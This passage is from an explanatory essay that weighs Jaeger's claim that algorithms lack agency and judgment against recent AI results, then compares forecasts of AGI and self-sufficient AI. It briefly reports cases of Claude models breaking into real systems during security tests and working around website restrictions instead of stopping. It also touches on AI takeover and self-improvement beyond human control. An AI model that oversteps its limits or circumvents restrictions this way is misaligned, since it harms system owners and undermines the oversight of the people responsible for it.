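where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. Simple environments therefore count for much more than complicated ones. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment.

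Legg and Hutter do not specify how the agent works internally, so it could be a program or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. Two machines that always acted alike would get the same intelligence score, even if one generated its own electricity and the other used somebody else's. Every agent also gets its goal from outside, through rewards, much as a dog learns a trick when a trainer gives it treats.

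Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out the choice of goals, which Jaeger considers essential. Jaeger told Brain Inspired that equating intelligence with problem solving is a recent habit, dating from around the Second World War, and that earlier thinkers put good judgment first. The psychologist Alfred Binet, whom Legg and Hutter cite, described the core of intelligence as judgment or good sense, which supports Jaeger's claim. Legg and Hutter can answer that judgment still counts in their measure, because an agent with poor judgment earns less reward.

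The formula's weights are easier to criticize. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects giving more weight to simple ones. A supporter of Jaeger could add that a large world probably takes a very long program to describe, so the formula gives almost no weight to the situations in which algorithms are supposed to fail.

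Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the researchers behind the program-soup experiments, opposes Jaeger on different grounds. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he argues that life and intelligence are both computational. Von Neumann's machine reproduces by reading and copying a coded description, which is a computation, and brains and language models both work by predicting what comes next. Like Jaeger, he sees life and intelligence as closely related, but on his view a program can be intelligent without building its own computer. His claim about life is harder to accept in full, because von Neumann's machine also has to move parts around, which computation alone doesn't do.

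### Common sense

These positions lead to different expectations about what AI can do, and by December 2026 there was a lot of evidence to compare them with.

Jaeger thinks nobody can define common sense in general terms, because it depends on the place, the time and the people involved. A program that follows formal rules should therefore do badly at jobs that depend on unwritten expectations.

Software projects involve many such expectations. AI agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether the person in charge of a project would accept an AI's changes, which depends on more than whether the program runs. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. That score is far from reliable, but a system with no common sense would be expected to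 fail completely.

The business trials produced some striking lapses, such as the eggs ordered for a café without a stove.

A defender of Jaeger could say that the lapses show what these systems really are, and that their successes only reproduce human judgments from the training data. The systems probably did get their common sense from those judgments. But people also pick up most of theirs from others, and an employer who needs a sensible decision may not care where it came from.

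### Ambiguous and ill-defined situations

Jaeger relies on a theory by the psychologist John Vervaeke and colleagues, who call the process of picking out what matters "relevance realization". Jaeger says this process isn't a computation, but in *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) used the theory to design a computer program.

Their program, R3CON, has a language model answer questions about large collections of documents. The model reads the collection twice, each time writing a note on what each document contributes to answering the question. On the second pass, it sees its earlier notes on all the other documents, but not its note on the one it is rereading, so that it can interpret that document afresh. It then designs a suitable way to organize the information, such as a table or graph, fills it in and writes code to work out the answer.

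In one example, the systems had to identify everyone Dracula killed, directly or indirectly, on his voyage to England and during his stay there. A newspaper article in the novel mentions an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's wheel. Only a reader who also knows the captain's log, which ends with his plan to tie his hands to the wheel, can tell that the corpse is his. R3CON found all 13 victims, and none of the nine other systems did. Most of the others used the same language model as R3CON, so training on the novel can't easily explain the difference. On two sets of test questions, R3CON beat the best other system by about 20 and 8.4 percentage points.

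A program can therefore change what it treats as relevant as it learns more, even though nothing is at stake for it. Jaeger and those who agree with him can fairly reply that people asked the questions and that each had a right answer, whereas in many real situations no one poses a question and there is no right answer.

The best evidence for Jaeger here is four cases described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models came across evidence that the systems were real but gave it too little weight. They kept to the frame they had been given when they should have questioned it, which is the weakness Jaeger predicts.

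However, people also trust false briefings. The models found the evidence but misjudged it, which is different from being unable to see beyond the frame. It is also unclear why self-maintenance would help, since an agent that had to protect its own existence might be more careful or might take greater risks to finish the job.

### New representations

Roli and colleagues illustrate this ability with a riddle that looks like an algebra exercise. The solution is to count the closed loops in the digits, so an 8 is worth two and a 9 is worth one. Solving it requires switching from treating the digits as numbers to looking at their shapes.

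Roli and colleagues believe that mathematical discovery depends on insight, which they say is not algorithmic. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, described his work as stumbling around in a dark room until he found the light switch, then moving on to the next dark room. Roli and colleagues call each of these moments of finding the switch an insight.

AI has since solved several famous open problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. If insight means finding a new way to look at a problem that experts had failed to solve, an algorithm has now shown insight.

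Jaeger could point out that the 2023 paper already listed long mathematical proofs among the things algorithms do well, because mathematics is a small world. The AI's proof was in a sense already contained in axioms that people wrote down. But Wiles's proof also follows from axioms. If following from axioms makes the AI's construction mere deduction, then Wiles had no insight either, and the coffee-room riddle and the dark rooms no longer show a difference between people and machines.

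### Choosing goals

Jaeger's position looks strongest on whether AI systems can choose their own problems. People had already posed the famous open problems and decided they were worth solving. The coding agents and the agents in the business trials also had instructions. OpenLife's agents, which had no assigned job, were poor at finding tasks that would help them survive.

AI agents set their own smaller goals, sometimes against their instructions. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and that in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This fits poorly with Jaeger's remark on the Brain Inspired podcast that computers execute instructions passively. But the agents were still pursuing the assigned task, though in a way nobody had approved, so a defender of his view can say that the final goal came from people.

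That answer is correct, and no achievement on an assigned task could refute it. The record can show only whether the lack of self-chosen goals makes AI worse at work that people want done. So far, this lack seems to matter most when the instructions are very open, such as an order to make money. Even then, the problem may instead be that current models have had little practice at choosing projects.

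### Which claims can fail

Some of Jaeger's claims are predictions about performance, such as that algorithms can't compete with people on problems that are ambiguous or ill-defined, or that require a change in the frame of reference. The results on documents, software and mathematics are strong evidence against this as a general rule, but the security incidents show that AI systems still have this weakness.

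In the July 2026 interview, Jaeger also said that AI models had recently been reaching a plateau. That claim failed about three months later, when OpenAI published the Unique Games proof. Jaeger's prediction that companies will find AI unable to replace workers whose jobs require judgment has not yet been settled.

Jaeger said in the same interview that the argument rests on how the machines are designed, not on empirical evidence. But an argument about design can be tested if it implies that a machine can't *do* something. The conclusion that algorithms never find anything truly new is untestable only because Roli and colleagues allow that a program can find what its categories contain implicitly. Whatever a program finds, one can say afterward that it was implicit in the program or its training.

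Other statements are about what words mean. If "agent" means a system that manufactures itself, then AI agents are not agents, and no proof or commercial success could change that. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that language models easily count as agents under theories that treat the mind as computation over representations, but have serious trouble qualifying under theories that tie the mind to a living body.

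*Toward aitiopoietic cognition* (2025) recommends comparing organisms and machines by the source of their goals instead of by performance. It adds that a child or a visiting alien who saw both only through a computer screen would notice no major difference. The origin of a system's goals is reasonable to study, but we can't predict from it how well the system will perform.

Roli and colleagues acknowledge that their argument might have no practical importance if no experiment could tell real agency from a good imitation. They answer that their account of agency also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves, which an account in terms of inputs and outputs does not. That is a good reason to use their concept in biology, but it doesn't support the further claim that a system without this kind of agency must perform worse.

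A direct test would compare two systems with the same software, one that maintained its own hardware and one that people maintained. If both did equally well on unfamiliar tasks, self-maintenance would not be necessary for performing them. Nobody can run this test yet, because no system that maintains its own hardware exists. The nearest thing so far is Man and colleagues' network, which could damage its own ability to learn. However, its advantage may have come from adjusting its learning rate rather than from the risk of damage.

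## Forecasts of general and self-sufficient AI

Forecasters disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists and whether it ever will. Matuschak described GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI." In January 2026 Cotra rejected a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was already AGI, because it couldn't yet do some useful mental work, such as managing a vending machine at a profit. Jaeger doubts that present methods will ever produce AGI.

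People who disagree this much about when powerful AI will arrive are often using different definitions of it. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the time until their median forecast, the date by which they think it as likely as not to have arrived. Depending on the definition, AI's inability to maintain itself can delay AGI by many years or not at all.

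### Definitions with and without physical work

METR, an organization that tests AI models, uses "AGI" for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even difficult projects that last for months. A system could meet this definition and still depend on technicians to replace its failed chips. OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," is less clear about physical work, since farming, building and repairing are economically valuable. But it requires only "most" such work, so a system without a body could qualify if physical work made up less than half of the total.

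The forecasting website Metaculus has a question about the first "general AI system" whose criteria include some physical skill. The system must hold a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to find out whether it is human. It must also assemble a model, reporting its progress and identifying objects as it works. Assembling a model is much less demanding than self-maintenance, however, and a robot could pass in a laboratory while still needing a technician to repair it.

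Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a much harder test. According to the news site Coinlive, he would call an AI general if, once loaded into robot bodies, it could continue civilization on its own after all humans suddenly disappeared. He admitted that this would be very difficult to measure.

Cotra's self-sufficient AI is similar, but she counts only the robots and factories that AI systems already have when the humans die. Her test therefore depends on how far companies have put AI's abilities to use, as well as on the abilities themselves, which are all that Buterin's test measures. For example, an AI able to run every power plant in the world might still lose its electricity before it had built enough robots to replace the people who had been running them.

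Cotra also requires that the AI systems be able to keep copying themselves indefinitely. Besides repairing existing equipment, they would have to find new materials and sources of power as the old ones ran out, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and perhaps protect themselves against geomagnetic storms. This covers most of what organisms do to stay alive, but for a whole industry instead of a single body. She chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves.

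| Definition | Physical skill needed? | Must AI maintain its own hardware? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel's AGI | No | No | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus's general AI | Yes, to assemble a model | No | September 2032, as of March 2026 |
| Buterin's AGI | Yes | Yes, starting with robot bodies | — |
| Cotra's self-sufficient AI | Yes | Yes, with the industry it already has | Cotra: more likely than not by early 2036; Lee: about 2076 |

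These dates don't get later as the requirements get harder. Cotra expects self-sufficient AI well before the experts expect AI that can do office work. Forecasters disagree so widely that it hides the effect of the definition on the dates.

### What the panel and the crowd were asked

The panel's figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

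- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The date of 2050 assumes that this happens, and so do the experts' 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about

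0.8 × 0.5 = 40%,

and it reaches 50% around 2057, if one draws a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065. This is a rough calculation, because it combines medians that may come from different people.

Panelists predicted when, if ever, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. This means the question can be settled definitively, but the panel might take years to agree. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanks the institute for revising an earlier report after an error involving this kind of question.

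The panel may also be too cautious about AI progress. In the same survey, experts forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new model. One short-range forecast is weak evidence about 2050, but the survey also came before AI solved several famous mathematical problems that autumn.

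Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) combines the forecasts of about 1,800 people who chose to take part. In late October 2025, the combined forecast was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. Copies saved by Longterm Wiki show April 2033 in late February 2026 and September 2032 in mid-March.

The Metaculus date is more than 17 years earlier than the expert panel's, even though only the Metaculus question requires a robot. This is partly because a system can meet the Metaculus criteria by passing a short list of tests, whereas the panel's AGI has to beat strong professionals in every office job at a reasonable price. The two groups may also hold different views about AI.

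Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a betting market that uses the Metaculus criteria, gives an expected date in 2036. This date is a mean, so a small chance of a very late arrival moves it much further than it would move a median.

Forecasts also change with the news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks when people expect AGI to arrive. Almost everyone in it who changed their date during 2025 moved it later, and everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

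### Forecasts that leave upkeep out

Some cognitive forecasts are calculations, which makes it easy to check whether upkeep plays any part. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, predicts when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its simplest model starts from how much AI speeds up those engineers' work. One of the forecasters estimates that AI currently makes them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

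log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

Counting from August 2026, that gives the spring of 2028. Nothing in the calculation describes a robot, a mine or a power plant.

The project's full model extends to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but it leaves out the possibility that AI will automate hardware research. One of the forecasters thinks that including this would make the last stage quite unlikely to take more than five years. So in this kind of forecast, AGI would arrive sooner if AI could improve its own hardware, but it may arrive even if AI can't.

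An older example is Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors," which she discussed with Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021). The report estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using biological comparisons such as the computation a human brain does while growing up and the computation done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history. It then projected when somebody would be able to afford that much computation. The comparisons covered only computing and learning. They did not need to include how animals feed and heal themselves, because people would supply the computers.

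People's ability to supply hardware can still affect forecasts of purely cognitive AGI. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects growth in computing power to start slowing within about three years, because of limits on either production or investment. AI that could build chip factories might relieve a production limit. AI's inability to do such physical work could therefore delay even purely cognitive AGI, mainly by limiting computing power, though this would slow progress rather than stop it.

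### Cotra against Lee

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee gave these numbers in conversation without calculating them, and Lee said it was hard to put a number on it. The magazine arranged the conversation because they had already been arguing about the subject online, so their numbers can't show what informed people in general believe. Their exchange is more useful for finding out which facts the disagreement depends on.

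Cotra's forecast is much higher than Lee's. If the chance were the same every year, Cotra's 50% within ten years would work out to about 7% a year, and Lee's figure for the next 20 years would work out to at most about 0.5% a year.

Waiting to see who is right would settle little. Cotra gave about a 50% chance that AI would still need people in 2036, and Lee gave at least 90%. If AI does still need people then, someone who had trusted both forecasters equally should favor Lee by only about two to one. If AI has become self-sufficient by then, the same person should favor Cotra by at least five to one.

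Part of the disagreement is about how many robots the AI systems would need. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype as capable as a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Cotra talks about millions. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 useful humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. After n years they will have made

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

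robots, which passes one million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth, if none wear out. So a million robots would fit easily within Cotra's ten years, but 100 million would not, even if today's robots were already good enough. Lee thinks they aren't, mainly because of their hands and the cost of repairs.

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra wants to see how quickly robot hands improve and how many humanoid robots manufacturers make. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to come later. Lee would move his forecast date earlier if humanoid robots became cheap, reliable and numerous faster than he expects, even if their hands were still poor.

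If factories filled with specialized machines but humanoid robots stayed rare, Cotra would count this as progress, because machines would be taking over more of the work, but Lee would see it as a sign that people were still essential for the remaining tasks.

Lee and Cotra both expect AI to reach weaker milestones before complete self-sufficiency. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra suspects such milestones will matter more to policymakers than complete self-sufficiency, which she calls a pretty late milestone.

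### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra has also divided the road to full automation into stages. She compares how much output an industry would lose if its people stopped working with how much it would lose without its machines:

- **Adequacy.** Without people, the machines still produce something. In farming, the loss today would be 100%, because tractors and harvesters would just stand in the fields.
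- **Parity.** Losing the AI would hurt output more than losing all the people.
- **Supremacy.** Output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached this stage, since a human partner can only get in a computer's way.

The share of output lost by removing people and the share lost by removing machines need not add up to 100%. For example, farms would probably lose well over 90% of their yields without machinery, and would lose all of them without farmers.

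Cotra applies the three stages to both AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. Production includes chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. In her 2026 essay, she thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy, because AI agents left to do the research alone would get badly stuck within weeks. But she wouldn't have been very surprised to learn that it had, and she expected it to reach adequacy within a couple of years. She expected research parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. Greenblatt gives her median forecasts as early 2030 for parity in research and mid-2032 for parity in production.

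Adequacy in production is weaker than self-sufficiency. In the notation of the growth models, an industry makes new equipment at a rate p and loses old equipment at a rate d. If removing the people cuts its output by a share L, the industry can maintain itself only if

(1 − L) × p ≥ d, which means L ≤ 1 − d/p.

With Forethought's figure for US manufacturing (p = 0.48) and 10% wear a year, L can be at most 79% if an industry is to replace its equipment as fast as it wears out. An industry that lost 90% of its output without humans would pass Cotra's test of adequacy, but it would replace less than 5% of its equipment a year while 10% wore out. That industry could also have reached parity, if losing the AI instead would cut output by 95%.

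This may partly explain why Cotra's median forecast for production parity, mid-2032, is several years earlier than her forecast for self-sufficient AI, which she gave a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. The difference may also just reflect how rough the numbers are.

It will be hard to tell when some of these milestones have passed. No company would hand its research to AI systems that could barely manage it, so nobody will run the experiment that would show whether they were adequate. Cotra expects a similar period of doubt about self-sufficiency, when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining people are.

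### How much time physical work adds

Comparing one person's dates for milestones with and without physical work best shows how the physical gap affects a forecast.

| Forecaster | Mainly cognitive milestone | Milestone that includes physical industry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Research parity, early 2030 | Production parity, mid-2032 | About 2½ years |
| Greenblatt | Research parity, early 2031 | Parity in AI production and in war, late 2034 | Nearly 4 years |
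| Lee | AI able to direct the necessary work, possibly within 10 years | Self-sufficient AI, in 50 years | Perhaps 40 years |

Lee's first entry comes from Cotra's summary of an online post in which he said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, so it is not a median. His row still shows that someone can expect very capable AI fairly soon and think self-sufficient AI is decades away.

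Greenblatt points out that the difference between two medians usually overstates the typical wait between the events. Suppose AI research parity has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, and the step from there to production parity independently has the same odds. The median for each step is one year. But the chance of finishing both within two years is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and the next possible total is 11 years, which is therefore the median for production parity. The medians for research parity and production parity are ten years apart, although the second step most likely takes one year.

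The same effect would make the usual wait shorter than 2½ years for Cotra and shorter than four for Greenblatt. Both believe AI that had taken over most research would speed up the physical work enormously.

AI might become self-sufficient before it becomes generally intelligent. Replying to a reader of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt explained that running an industry takes many robots but not AI that beats the top experts at every kind of mental work. Companies may have time to build the robots first if AI improves slowly, but the mental abilities probably come first if it improves quickly. Bacteria offer some support for the idea that self-sufficiency doesn't require general intelligence, since they maintain and reproduce themselves without it. However, they inherited the machinery for doing so, and somebody would have to design the industrial equivalent.

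### Whether self-improving software could close the gap

Cotra and Greenblatt expect the physical gap to close quickly largely because they expect AI to improve itself. Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. The successor would then develop the next one, and so on.

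According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems in May 2026, but no AI system could yet build its successor without a lot of human help. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that systems can keep useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at making further changes. The studies it covers have not yet shown self-improvement that reliably speeds up.

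Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its successor with no human involvement. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, told Harvard Gazette that anyone with a firm timetable strikes him as "deluded or selling something," but added that some of the boldest expectations of 10 or 15 years ago had come true.

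A successor in this sense is a new set of weights and software. The computer scientist Peter Bentley objects in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that better AI also needs better hardware, training, and testing in the real world. Given enough chips, software might do the training by itself. The hardware and real-world tests are harder because they require making physical objects and trying them out.

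Better software could make up for the lack of new hardware, but only partly and for a time. Cotra suggests that AI systems could at first increase their numbers by becoming more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. By the earlier rough estimate, a data center with no technicians and no spares left would lose half its servers every 14 to 34 months. Each doubling of efficiency would make up for one such halving. A thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, would keep the number of copies at or above its starting level for roughly 12 to 28 years, if the power stayed on. By then only about one server in a thousand would still work.

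To last longer, the AI would have to build things. Cotra expects automated research to produce systems that need far less data than today's models to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, mines and chip factories. She thinks the remaining work would mainly be making enough robots and putting AI in charge of them. These skills would remove the obstacle if robots are limited mainly by poor control. If Lee is right that robots also lack good hands and durable parts, the AI would first have to invent better hands and parts.

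AI could produce new designs very quickly, but testing them takes time. Checking that a motor for a robot's elbow lasts 10,000 hours takes almost 14 months of continuous running. Engineers can speed up the test with heavier loads, but they need evidence that these wear out the motor in the same way as ordinary use. Simulation helps only where it matches reality, and the truss robots moved much worse on real carpet than in simulation.

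Bentley's objection is strong against the idea that AI could become self-sufficient just by rewriting its software. It is a much weaker reason to expect AGI to come late, because people are already building and testing hardware for AI companies on an enormous scale. It also doesn't show how long the physical work would take if very capable AI organized it. Many tests could run at the same time, and better theory might make some unnecessary.

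Cotra also describes a route that would not require most of the robots. AI far more intelligent than people might direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. She thinks nobody can confidently give this a very low probability. Lee agrees that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to sustain itself, but thinks it might need a completely different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. He notes that airplanes outdo birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that can land on a branch and has a bird's energy efficiency. He also doesn't think anyone knows how to use ordinary manufacturing methods to make something that heals as a cut finger does.

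The synthetic cells built so far support Lee's caution, since even SpudCell needs ribosomes from living bacteria. Even a microscopic machine that copied itself perfectly could keep an AI running only if it also carried out the AI's computations, or built and repaired the chips and power supplies the AI runs on.
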